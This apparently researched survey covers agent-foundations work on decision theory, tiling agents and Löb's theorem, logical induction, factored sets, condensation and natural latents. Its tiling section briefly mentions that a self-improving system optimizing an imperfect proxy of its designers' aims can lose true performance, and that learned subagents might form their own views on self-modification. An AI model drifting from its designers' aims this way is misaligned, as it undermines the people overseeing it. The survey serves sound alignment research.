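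In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to define a class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues extended and corrected this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). Leike and Taylor, who were among the coauthors, acknowledged that their earlier paper had not quite stated or proved a solution to the problem as Kalai and Lehrer posed it.

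The new paper proves that Bayesian players with these beliefs come close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game whose rules they know, meaning that no player could gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. It also covers players who don't know the rules. They use Thompson sampling, in which a player picks one hypothesis at random according to her beliefs and acts as if it were true. The strategies are "limit-computable", which means that a program can produce better and better approximations but can't determine how close they are. The result shows that consistent mutual prediction is possible in principle, but it doesn't provide a practical way to build such a player.

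Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that Elliot Catt and colleagues described in 2023, raises a similar problem. It predicts its own actions instead of planning them, so its own behavior has to be among the hypotheses it considers. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs. Google researchers reached a similar result in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) and introduced their own variant of the oracle. They point out that Self-AIXI models itself, but not as part of its environment. They therefore study agents that model themselves as part of their environment and can treat their own choices as evidence about others running similar algorithms. Such agents can cooperate in cases where Wyeth's players would not. In a single prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, a player defects if she treats her copy's choice as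 independent of her own.

This comes closer to embedded agency than the other work on games, but it treats a choice as evidence, which causes problems for evidential decision theory in the smoking lesion case. Reflective oracles also remove the limits on computation that make logical uncertainty a problem.

### The line in late 2026

Decision theory has survived the loss of MIRI's team fairly well. Since June 2024, researchers with jobs at Carnegie Mellon, the University of Waterloo, Google and Anthropic have published new theorems on program games and mutual prediction. Conitzer's group did not depend on MIRI for its existence, and its questions make sense to game theorists uninterested in MIRI's reasons for asking them. None of these researchers has defined what would follow if a fixed algorithm returned a different output. Writers on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum were still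 arguing in June and July 2026 about whether that question makes sense.

Gillen lists reflective oracles among the work that Resolution's team wants to build on, along with UDT and FDT, which Demski has defended for years. The team's game theory project has just begun, and Gillen announced it without any results.

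## Reasoning under logical uncertainty and trust between agents

With a reflective oracle, an agent could look up what any other agent was going to do. Without one, it can't predict in detail what a smarter successor will do, and if it could, it would have little use for the successor. It has to trust the successor on more general grounds, such as knowing what it is trying to achieve. *Understanding Trust*, a Manifund grant proposal that Demski drafted in late 2024, compares this to trusting a strong chess program to win without being able to predict its moves. MIRI's researchers tried to make this kind of trust precise, at first with proofs and later with probabilities.

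### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A design "tiles" if an agent with that design would choose to build successors with the same design.

Their agent takes an action only if it finds a proof, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. Suppose it is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T. It can read the successor's code, so it would like to argue as follows:

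1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can prove line 1 by reading the code, but it can't prove line 2 in T, even though it relies on T's proofs every time it acts.

The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb's theorem says that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if T already proves P. For example, T can prove "if T proves that pressing the red button is safe, then it is safe" only if T already proves that pressing the button is safe. So before building a successor, the agent would have to check every action the successor might take, which it can't do if it can't foresee them.

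The proof relies on three properties of T, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- Necessitation: if T proves P, then T also proves □P.
- Axiom K: T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), so it can reason about combining proofs.
- Axiom 4: T proves □P → □□P.

It also needs a sentence S that refers to itself. Using a method of Kurt Gödel's, a logician can write an S that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then P". T then proves S ↔ (□S → P). The derivation has seven steps:

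1. Assume that T proves □P → P.
2. T proves S → (□S → P), because that is half of what defines S. By necessitation and axiom K, T also proves □S → (□□S → □P).
3. Axiom 4 supplies □S → □□S, so T proves □S → □P.
4. Combining this with the assumption that □P → P, T proves □S → P.
5. But □S → P is exactly what S states, so T proves S.
6. By necessitation, T proves □S.
7. From □S and □S → P, T proves P.

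If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that T is consistent. T can prove this only if it also proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

The agent could avoid this problem by reasoning in a stronger system that can prove T reliable, and then approving a successor that uses T. But the successor would have the same problem, so each generation of an AI system that is supposed to improve itself would have to use a weaker system than the last.

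### Prices instead of proofs

People trust many claims that they can't prove, some more than others. To describe this, MIRI needed probabilities for logical statements, but the ordinary laws of probability don't allow for uncertainty about logic. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. Anyone who hasn't computed it should presumably think there is a 10 percent chance that it is a 7. If it is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, since any statement implies a mathematical truth. A statement can't be less probable than something that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

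Garrabrant and his coauthors replaced the perfect Bayesian with a market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share that day. A slow "deductive process" keeps proving theorems, which settles what some of the shares are worth. The traders are programs that buy and sell based on the prices.

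The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. This criterion relaxes an old argument for the laws of probability, in which a bookmaker can guarantee a profit against anyone whose beliefs violate those laws. A bookmaker who knew all of mathematics could always take money from a reasoner who didn't, so the new criterion only requires the reasoner to be safe from bookmakers who have to work out their bets in a reasonable time.

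Suppose that no efficient program can predict distant digits of π better than by guessing, and that the reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit is a 7" at 15 cents. A trader can sell one share for each digit. It collects 15 cents per share and pays out $1 about one time in ten, so it gains 5 cents per share on average. If it bets small amounts and waits for the deductive process to settle the earlier digits, it can limit its losses and keep earning forever. The criterion rules this out, so the price can't stay at 15 cents. It can't stay at 5 cents either, because another trader would get rich by buying. The price has to approach 10 cents as n grows. Once the deductive process computes a digit, the price of its share goes to $1 or to nothing.

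Traders also force the prices to be logically consistent before anyone has a proof. If a program outputs a single number, it can't output both 0 and 1. A reasoner that hadn't run the program might price the claims "it outputs 0" and "it outputs 1" at 80 cents each, but then a trader could sell one share of each for $1.60 and pay out at most $1.

Garrabrant and his coauthors proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Roughly, their algorithm pools all the efficient traders into a single firm and gives each a limited budget. Every day it searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing.

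Dozens of properties follow from the criterion, and the most important one for tiling is self-trust. Suppose the inductor prices "the digit is a 7" at 10 cents today. If we assume its price will be above 95 cents on some later day, then its price today under that assumption must also be about 95 cents or more. Otherwise a trader could profit by buying now and selling later. The inductor defers to its later price because more computation will have gone into it, and it can do this without first working out how it will reach that price.

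Löb's theorem doesn't block this kind of trust. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport recount in *Understanding Trust* (2025). Self-reference also causes fewer problems. For example, the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" is true and worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents, and worthless otherwise. An inductor's price for such sentences approaches 50 cents, until no efficient trader can tell whether the price is below 50 cents.

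Garrabrant and his coauthors called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and has only weak bounds on how long its good properties take to appear. It doesn't make decisions, not even about which statements to think about next. The self-trust theorem covers only beliefs, and an agent can fully trust its future beliefs and still want to change its future choices. For example, a causal decision theorist who expects to face Newcomb's problem would want to become a one-boxer before the predictor examines it. A theory of trust between agents therefore has to include a theory of choice, and MIRI didn't have one that worked with logical induction.

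### The program Demski took with him

When Demski left MIRI, he called tiling agents his main research program and described the broader question as when one intelligence can trust another. A reader asked whether "tiling" meant something like high-fidelity copying. He answered that a successor could change radically as long as it kept the properties that matter for safety, and that the hard part was trusting something at least as intelligent as oneself.

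By then he was no longer trying to get around Löb's theorem. In the comments on *Seeking Collaborators*, his project description from late 2024, he wrote that probabilistic results could be strong enough and needed "much less suspicious-looking solutions". He also thought demanding a safety proof for every action was a mistake. He preferred to prove that a whole system has some safety property and that the property tiles under reasonable assumptions, then check what happens if those assumptions are slightly wrong.

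One commenter questioned whether the problem was worth working on, since researchers might find it easier to prove something useful if they assumed that an AI system's learning algorithm stays fixed, however capable the system becomes. Demski replied that if nobody understands the algorithm, nobody can rule out that it will produce agents inside the system with their own views on self-improvement. Proofs about what the system eventually converges to wouldn't rule this out either, because any interesting system would take too long to converge. This is a good reason to study self-modification even in systems whose designers never intended it. But it doesn't show that tiling theorems will apply to such systems, since those theorems assume that somebody knows how the agent makes decisions.

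Demski wanted to apply tiling to four relationships: an AI system's trust in its successors, people's trust in an AI system, an AI system's trust in people, and an agent's trust in itself. An AI system that trusted people enough to let them correct it or switch it off would be corrigible. Demski treats an agent's trust in itself as a test of decision theories, because a theory that recommends replacing itself with another theory is flawed.

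Demski wrote that he knew of no one else still working on tiling. He thought this was partly because people expected AI to advance too quickly for such theoretical work to matter. In the grant proposal, he named slow progress as the biggest problem with the research and added that abstract work often takes decades to find a use. MIRI gave a very similar reason for ending the team. Demski answered that the subject was neglected relative to its importance and that better funding or AI assistance might speed it up, although he admitted that the help could still come too late.

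### Theorems about self-trust

*Understanding Trust*, the paper Demski wrote with two of his AI Safety Camp students, is dated March 11, 2025. The other two students, Hanna Gábor and Roman Malov, commented on a draft. According to *Understanding Trust Overview Presentations*, the group scheduled a public talk for April 24 on its ideas.

Demski and colleagues say that one agent trusts another if it has the chance to modify the other and doesn't want to. They apply this definition to updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent already follows the policy it would have chosen in advance, so it has no obvious reason to rewrite itself, but as far as they knew, nobody had published a proof that it wouldn't.

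Their easiest theorem is about UDT 1.1, which chooses an entire policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's reward depends on what it does and not on how it thinks or which programming language it runs on. Suppose a robot's policy includes rewiring itself with a soldering iron. Under another policy, the robot only pretends to solder and then behaves exactly as the rewired robot would have. In a fair world the two policies are worth the same, so the robot never strictly prefers to rewire itself.

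Demski and his coauthors don't find this satisfying, because the robot makes every decision in one enormous calculation, which leaves nothing for its later self to decide and therefore nothing to trust. They want theorems that respect what they call the Vingean Principle, following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Under this principle, a theory of trust should cover agents that can't predict what they will later do.

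The older UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, it chooses red and gets only $5. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself. The paper proves that UDT 1.0 tiles by assuming that such traps never arise, but it calls this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

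Their best theorem makes the agent reason about its own decision rule. Suppose the robot is wondering whether to rewire itself today so that it will press the green button tomorrow:

1. Rewiring itself is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so today and pressing green tomorrow anyway.
2. That can't be worth more than the best available combination of an action today and an action tomorrow.
3. The robot doesn't know which button it will press tomorrow, but it knows the rule it will use to choose. It expects that rule to do at least as well as the best combination.
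4. It therefore expects to do at least as well by leaving its circuits alone and taking the best action available today.

This time the robot trusts its later self without predicting what that self will do. Under the theorem, the robot never strictly prefers to modify itself, but it might still do so when the options are tied. The theorem also covers only modifications that change a single later action and cause no further modifications. Demski and colleagues expect to relax this restriction but not to remove it. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it never sees all the consequences.

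Step 3 contains the most troublesome assumption, which they call "Faith in Joint Argmax". The robot may not know its next choice, but it must either know or overestimate how valuable that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what it is, and they admit that the assumption almost violates the Vingean Principle. The robot must also form expectations about its own expectations, which ordinary probability theory handles badly. They present all these results as mathematical sketches.

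### Adding logical uncertainty

Logical induction was supposed to fix both weaknesses, since it describes reasoners that don't know all the consequences of their own beliefs but can still reason about themselves. Eisenstat had a limited, unpublished tiling result for a decision theory based on it. Demski and Martín Soto had tried to combine logical induction with UDT in 2023. By Demski's account, their version of UDT was not very good, and it yielded no tiling theorem. Even so, Demski believed he was close to a solution when he drafted his grant proposal.

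UDT relies on the agent's earliest beliefs. These may be reasonable if the agent is uncertain only about the outside world. But a logical inductor's earliest probabilities can be almost anything because it has done so little computation, and an agent shouldn't commit forever to what it believed then.

Demski and colleagues approach this through a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, who predicts people perfectly, flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, provided you would have paid after heads. Once you see heads, paying only loses you $10. But an agent using UDT still pays, because before the flip this policy has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45.

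Now suppose the coin is biased by an unknown amount and Omega first shows you some practice flips. If Omega asks only what you would have done after seeing those particular flips, UDT uses them to estimate the bias and pays if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over everything you might have seen, UDT ignores the practice flips and always pays. So an updateless agent learns from evidence unless it has a particular reason not to. Demski and his coauthors would like an agent to treat the results of its own thinking the same way, so that it isn't stuck with its terrible early beliefs.

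They don't know how to achieve this. It isn't even clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking. They propose using the agent's complete list of beliefs as the observation, but on any day that list is far longer than any statement to which the inductor has assigned a probability. Eisenstat devised a modified version, Bayesian logical induction, that extends the probabilities to such long statements, and an appendix to the paper describes it. Soto suggested a further rule that if the agent believes something holds for every case, it should also believe it for each particular case, however long the statement. Demski and colleagues conjecture that conditions like these will be enough for a more realistic tiling theorem, but they haven't proved it.

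A later manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, tries to repair the troublesome assumption directly. It lets the agent misjudge the value of its future choice by ε, and shows that the agent then values modifying itself at most ε more than leaving itself unchanged. Other errors, such as misjudging which action is best, add to this bound. The manuscript then uses the theory of bounded inductive rationality, which Demski published with Oesterheld and Conitzer, to argue that a learning agent's average error shrinks to zero over time. Its main version also needs a condition that limits how the agent's choices in different situations depend on each other. The manuscript offers two ways to drop this condition, one of which requires the agent to explore.

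The manuscript shows no sign of peer review. Even if its proofs are correct, a guarantee about average error is odd for this problem. An agent whose errors vanish on average may still make a large one early on, and if that error leads it to rewrite itself, it may not get another chance to learn. The manuscript still allows only modifications that change a single later action, which makes such an error less serious within the model but not in the cases people worry about.

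### When people should trust AI

Demski has since changed direction. In one of his MATS profiles, he starts from an agent that trusts itself and prefers applicants who know updateless decision theory. In a newer profile, he says he now gives lower priority to perfecting decision theory and wants to model something a little closer to what happens at the leading AI companies.

He now imagines two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other the progress of AI. Both learn from evidence in the usual way, so the difficulties of updatelessness don't arise. The question is when one inductor should trust the other. The self-trust theorem doesn't answer this, because it covers only an inductor's trust in its own later prices. Two inductors that learn the same mathematics will eventually agree about everything they can prove or refute. But until then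 one may be far ahead of the other, and they may disagree forever about statements that no proof can settle. The human inductor would need some reason to believe that the AI's prices are better than its own.

Demski described this work in a 2026 post, *What comes with cheap math*. He hopes it will show when self-improving AI systems are likely to turn out well or badly. He did some of the work with Claude 4.8 and couldn't say whether this was faster than working alone. Working with Claude shifted his attention from the mathematics to intuitions. That may suit research whose main difficulty is finding the right question, but it also means that having somebody else check the theorems is more important.

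At Resolution, Garrabrant and Eisenstat are well placed to do so. Eisenstat contributed several ideas to *Understanding Trust*. Gillen connects the team's project on trust and legitimacy to that paper and to an earlier essay, *Meaning and Agency*. He doesn't explain what "legitimacy" adds to trust, and he hasn't yet reported any results.

### Work outside the former team

Demski's claim to be the only person still working on tiling was only slightly exaggerated. James Payor, who isn't on MIRI's lists of its agent foundations staff, published a short result in May 2025. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) suggests that an agent should try to prove that there will be safety proofs in the future, instead of proving safety directly. This avoids the step that Löb's theorem forbids. An agent that knows its successor acts only on proofs can easily show that a proof will exist whenever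 the successor acts, without having to argue that whatever T proves is true. The people who build the agent have to believe that instead. Payor noted that someone else had suggested the idea 13 years earlier, and he asked readers for references and discussion.

Demski also hopes to use Payor's lemma in work on cooperation. By this lemma, if T proves □(□P → P) → P, then T proves P. The proof takes a few lines and doesn't need a self-referential sentence like S, so the lemma might replace Löb's theorem when agents reason about whether to cooperate.

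*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* approaches the obstacle through the formal logics that philosophers, economists and computer scientists use to describe knowledge and belief. The usual logics of knowledge assume that whatever an agent knows is true, and the usual logic of belief assumes that an agent believes its own beliefs are true. By Löb's theorem, if an agent can form sentences about itself, either assumption forces it to believe everything, including contradictions. The paper proposes two alternative logics that avoid this problem and consistently describe an agent that can reflect on its own beliefs. This is a smaller goal than showing when an agent should approve a successor.

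*The Self-Improvement Problem* (October 2026) cites tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle as related work, but its own results are closer to the theory of what computers can and can't calculate. It discusses the Gödel machine, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003 that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will raise its expected utility. One result is that when a system improves itself according to an imperfect measure of what its designers want, its true performance can fall even if it never modifies its goals. Proving that such a system's goals survive self-modification would therefore not help much.

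No university department or AI company appears to have a group studying tiling. The outside work consists of separate papers and posts, and the former MIRI researchers still supply most of the definitions it uses.

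## Models of the world and theories of concepts

People who ask an AI system to protect something need a reason to think that its concept of that thing roughly matches theirs. Good predictions don't guarantee this. The philosopher W. V. Quine popularized the point that two models can agree on every testable prediction and still have completely different internal structures. So an AI system could, in principle, predict what people do without having any concept that matches "person".

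*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that minds seem to share many concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what a word is likely to mean before they hear it. Engineers have successfully merged parts of different neural networks, which suggests that the networks developed similar internal representations. But this evidence is about existing minds, and people would like a guarantee that also covers minds nobody has built yet.

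MIRI's researchers came to study concepts through embedded agency, because an agent smaller than its world has to divide that world into a manageable number of variables, causes and concepts. Garrabrant studied how an agent could do this without being given the variables first. Eisenstat later asked when two agents would end up with the same concepts.

### From Cartesian frames to factored sets

Garrabrant began with the division between an agent and its environment. A Cartesian frame represents this division, in effect, as a table. Each row is something the agent might do, each column is a way the environment might be, and each cell contains the world that results. The same worlds can fill many different tables, so a researcher can treat either a whole committee or one of its members as the agent without changing any facts. Garrabrant introduced the idea in 2020 and, with MIRI's support,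 wrote it up with two philosophers from the University of California, Irvine (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, *Cartesian Frames*, 2021).

The tables show little about the order of events. Garrabrant (2021) used a more general structure for that in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*.

A partition divides a set into non-overlapping parts. For the four two-bit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, the question "what is the first bit?" gives the partition {00, 01} and {10, 11}. A factorization is a collection of partitions, each with at least two parts, such that any choice of one part from each partition has exactly one element in common. The first bit and the second bit together pick out one string, so they form a factorization. Either bit also forms a factorization when paired with whether the two bits are equal. The only other factorization is the trivial one, the single question "which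 string is it?"

A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations. The partitions in the factorization are called factors. A Cartesian frame is roughly the case with two factors, the agent and the environment. A set of 6 elements has 61 factorizations, and a set of 12 has more than 13 million. Garrabrant was surprised to find that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences didn't include these numbers, and he added them.

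The factors represent independent sources of randomness. Garrabrant uses them to define three terms:

- The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that anyone needs to know to work out its value.
- Two variables are orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common.
- X comes strictly before Y if Y's history contains all of X's history and at least one more factor.

X is "before" Y if revealing the factors one at a time, in any order, never settles X later than Y. Garrabrant's main theorem is that two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. He also proved this for conditional independence, where the value of a third variable is already known.

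### Inferring which bit came first

Suppose somebody records many two-bit strings, of which 56 percent are 00, 14 percent are 01, 6 percent are 10 and 24 percent are 11. Let X be the first bit, Y the second, and V their "exclusive or" (X xor Y), which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

The bits differ 20 percent of the time whether the first bit is 0 (14 out of 70) or 1 (6 out of 30), so X and V are independent. Y and V are not, because the bits differ about 10 percent of the time when the second bit is 0 and about 37 percent of the time when it is 1. If we assume that X and V are independent because their histories don't overlap, we can infer the order of the two bits:

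1. Anyone who knows Y and V can work out X. Every factor in X's history is therefore in the history of Y or of V.
2. X and V have no factors in common, so all of X's history must be in Y's.
3. Anyone who knows Y and X can work out V. By the same reasoning, all of V's history is in Y's.
4. V varies, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history but not in X's.
5. Y's history therefore contains all of X's and something more, so X comes before Y.

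These numbers would result if a sender chose the first bit and a noisy line flipped it 20 percent of the time to produce the second.

Judea Pearl's causal graphs, which have arrows from causes to effects, also let researchers infer some of the order of events from statistics. Given only X and Y, Pearl's method shows that they are correlated but not which way the arrow points. It could find the order if somebody thought of a third variable, V, and supplied it. Garrabrant objected that Pearl's approach takes its list of variables as given. For example, a doctor who has misidentified a symptom is reasoning about the wrong variables, and more data about them may not help.

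The obvious alternative is to consider every variable you could define on the data. Many of these are functions of each other. Pearl's standard methods don't handle such variables well without experiments, but Garrabrant's approach allows for them from the start.

His approach has trouble with coincidences. If all four strings are equally common, Y is also independent of V, and the same argument implies that Y comes before X. The two conclusions can't both be true, so no factored set fits the data. Garrabrant acknowledged that he had no reasonable way to handle this case. He expected it to arise often in logical induction, which was a setback because he had hoped to learn from a logical inductor's probabilities which mathematical facts depend on which others. Functional decision theory still lacks an account of these dependencies.

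### Better concepts and a stricter idea of observation

The two-bit example also gives a partial account of what makes a good concept. Garrabrant adapts a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman to a symbol that is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green. People would normally describe the symbol by its number and color, but they could instead describe it by its number and whether it is "bleen" (a blue 0 or a green 1) or "grue" (a green 0 or a blue 1). This loses no information, because the

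color can be worked out from the other two facts. But if number and color vary independently, both come before "grue or bleen" in Garrabrant's sense, just as X and V come before Y. This makes them more basic, though not necessarily more useful, and Garrabrant claims only that being basic is part of what makes a concept good.

He also used factored sets to define what it means for an agent to observe something. An agent observes that a coin landed heads if its choice can't affect how the coin lands and, whenever the coin lands tails, its choice makes no difference to anything it cares about. It can then safely act as if tails were impossible. In counterfactual mugging, Omega's payment after tails depends on whether the agent would pay after heads, so the second condition fails. By this definition, an agent looking at the coin hasn't observed it. The definition shows how this coin differs from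 an ordinary one but doesn't settle whether the agent should pay.

Garrabrant left several basic questions open, including whether any algorithm can always determine, from a list of which variables are independent, if one variable must come before another. His theorem covers only finite sets, which rules out continuous time and most of physics. He called his ideas about applications speculative and expected some to be dead ends.

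### Factored space models

In December 2024, six months after the team left MIRI, *Factored space models* presented this work in a form that researchers in causality could compare with their own. Garrabrant had come up with the framework and the first proof of its main theorem. Matthias Mayer restated it in the language of random variables and found a more elegant proof, Magdalena Wache wrote most of the paper, and Eisenstat contributed some of the ideas that led to the framework. These four gave MIRI as an affiliation, so much of the work probably dates from before the split. The other two authors, Leon Lang of the University of Amsterdam and Holger Dell of Goethe University Frankfurt, helped with the exposition and editing.

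Garrabrant and colleagues show more exactly why causal graphs have trouble when one variable is a function of others. A gas's temperature, for example, is a function of the energies of all its particles, and a slightly inaccurate thermometer measures that temperature. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about the thermometer's reading from the particles' energies. The temperature also adds nothing for someone who already knows all the energies, because they can calculate it. Under the usual rules for inferring independence from a causal graph, these two facts would imply that the reading is independent of both the energies and the temperature. That is false, so no causal graph represents all three variables correctly.

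This matters for any description that uses several levels of detail, since facts at the higher level are usually functions of facts at the lower one. Researchers normally draw a separate graph for each level and specify how to translate between them. In a factored space, a single model can include both the particles and the temperature.

The paper's main theorem is a new form of Garrabrant's 2021 theorem. Two variables are "structurally independent" if they depend on different factors, and this holds exactly when they are statistically independent whatever the factors' probabilities. The definition is more complicated when an observer already has some information. If two people flip separate coins, each coin has its own history. But once an observer learns that the coins match, seeing either coin reveals the other, so each coin's history must include both.

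The paper also proves that any causal graph can be converted into a factored space with the same independence relations, but the reverse is not always possible. It strengthens the main theorem by showing that an independence is structural if it survives every sufficiently small change to the probabilities of the factors. This clarifies the problem with the four equally likely strings. With two fair coins, the first coin is independent of whether the coins match, but it no longer is if the second coin lands heads 51 percent of the time.

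### Condensation

A factored set shows which variables are more basic, but comparing two minds also requires knowing when their concepts will correspond. Eisenstat's theory of condensation addresses this. The name contrasts with compression, which makes a file as short as possible but usually makes it impossible to read any part without unpacking the whole. Demski (2026) writes in *Condensation and relevance* that condensation sorts information into separate droplets, so that someone can answer a typical question by looking at a small part of the information.

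*Condensation* (Demski, 2025), a review of the theory, explains it using the example of an information desk. Guests arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep the answers in notebooks, each labeled with the questions it helps to answer. When a guest has asked all their questions, a clerk fetches every notebook labeled with any of them. The only goal is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to carry.

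Suppose guests ask about fluid mechanics and population dynamics. Both answers use the same 100 pages on differential equations, and each needs another 50 pages of its own. These are the costs, in pages, of three ways to organize the material:

| Arrangement | Fluid mechanics only | Population dynamics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One big notebook | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| One complete notebook per subject | 150 | 150 | 300 |
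| A shared notebook and two short ones | 150 | 150 | 200 |

The last arrangement is at least as good as the others no matter what the guests ask. A librarian who cared only about having less to carry would therefore put differential equations in a separate notebook, which is also how a person would naturally divide the subject.

In the mathematical version, the questions are random variables and the notebooks are "latent" variables, meaning ones that an agent introduces to explain what it is interested in. Entropy, written H, replaces the page count and measures how much information a variable contains on average. For any set Q of questions,

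score(Q) = the sum of H(L | latents broader than L), over every latent L that helps to answer a question in Q.

A broader latent helps with all the questions that L does and at least one more. The clerk never fetches L without it, so L doesn't need to repeat what the broader latent contains. The score can't be lower than H(answers to Q), the total information in the answers. If the score equals that minimum for every possible Q, the condensation is perfect.

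Eisenstat proved that if two agents condense the same answers almost perfectly, their latent variables approximately correspond. The correspondence can be between groups of variables rather than single ones. In the perfect case, any of one agent's variables, together with the broader ones needed to interpret it, can be worked out from the matching group of the other agent's variables. Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, found this claim so clean that he first assumed he was misreading it. He summarizes it as saying that there is a right answer to what concepts the data contain, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on it.

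Eisenstat is less of an objectivist, and prefers to say that agents can share concepts without there being one universally correct way to represent the world. Demski notes that Eisenstat's theorem doesn't reflect this preference, because a perfect condensation is essentially unique whenever one exists.

### Where condensation falls short

Perfect condensations are rare because each notebook must be reconstructible from the answer to any single question it helps with. The fluid mechanics example meets this condition, since a person who fully understood that answer could write out the pages on differential equations. A series of flips of a coin with an unknown bias does not, because nobody can determine the bias from one flip. Eisenstat has been working on a weaker condition, which he calls "almost perfect condensation", that only requires a concept to be recoverable from a large share of the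 observations it affects. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) lists this among the main directions of current work, along with a version for individual strings of data that does not start from probabilities.

Some data have no perfect condensation, or even a nearly perfect one. Two fair coins are again an example. Suppose guests can ask how each coin landed and whether the coins match. Every arrangement of notebooks then uses more bits than necessary for some request. If each of the three answers has its own one-bit notebook, answering a guest who asks all three questions takes three bits, although any two answers determine the third. If the clerks keep notebooks only for the two coins, telling a guest only whether they match takes two bits, although the answer is one bit.

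Demski's other criticisms concern the theory as a model of thought. It ignores how much computation a task takes. The clerks can follow instructions of any length without penalty, so the theory doesn't address the limits that led MIRI to study logical uncertainty. He also finds the labels artificial. If an index could tell the clerks exactly what to fetch, they would do best to write out a separate, compressed answer to every possible request, and no shared concepts would appear. Demski suggests penalizing storage as well as retrieval, which would again discourage duplication, but that would be a different theory, and nobody knows whether an equally neat theorem holds for it.

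One reader of the review complained more broadly that mathematical theories of alignment often begin too general to be useful, need questionable assumptions to prove anything, and then leave out something crucial, such as the amount of computation required. Answering an earlier question in the same discussion, Demski said Eisenstat's theorem gives some evidence that different minds organize the same problem in similar ways, because it proves that they do under some conditions. That seems about right, but one of the conditions is that both agents want to know the same things. An AI system that wanted to know different things could divide up the same world differently. Eisenstat avoided calling his starting variables "observations" because dividing up observations already imposes concepts on them.

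### Natural latents

John Wentworth and David Lorell reached a similar theory from outside MIRI. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable has to account for everything that connects the two observations. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her concept corresponds to something in Bob's model, whichever latent variables he uses.

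Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable Λ "natural" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know Λ, the observations tell you nothing more about each other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from either observation alone.

Their standard example is temperature. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated pieces of a gas in equilibrium, the temperature can be determined from either state alone, and the two states are independent given the temperature.

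They proved that Alice can guarantee a translation exactly when her latent variable is natural. If it is, any information she has about it appears in both observations. Bob's latent variable accounts for everything the observations share, so it must contain that information too. His may also contain much else, but he can always compute Alice's from it.

The proof in the other direction starts by letting Bob use X₁ itself as his latent variable, which is allowed because X₁ trivially accounts for its own connection with X₂. If Alice's guarantee covers this case, her concept must be a function of X₁. Bob could equally use X₂, so her concept must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

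Exact natural latents exist only if the two observations share some quantity that each of them determines perfectly and are otherwise independent. This hardly ever happens, so Wentworth and Lorell proved their results for approximate cases too, where small failures of the conditions produce only small errors in the translation. For example, suppose Carol flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. Unless the coin is almost fair, the same side will very probably come up more often both times. Any variable that accounts for the connection between the two batches, such as the coin's bias, must nearly determine which side that is.

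Condensation and natural latents give the same result in simple cases. In the information desk example, the pages on differential equations are a natural latent of the two answers, because each answer contains them and the remaining pages are unrelated. In general, a natural latent yields a condensation with one shared notebook and one leftover notebook for each observation. Condensation also covers more complicated structures, where some concepts apply to every observation, others to only a few, and some details to just one. Natural latents describe only what several observations have in common, but their conditions are easier to state and check, which makes them easier to look for in real data.

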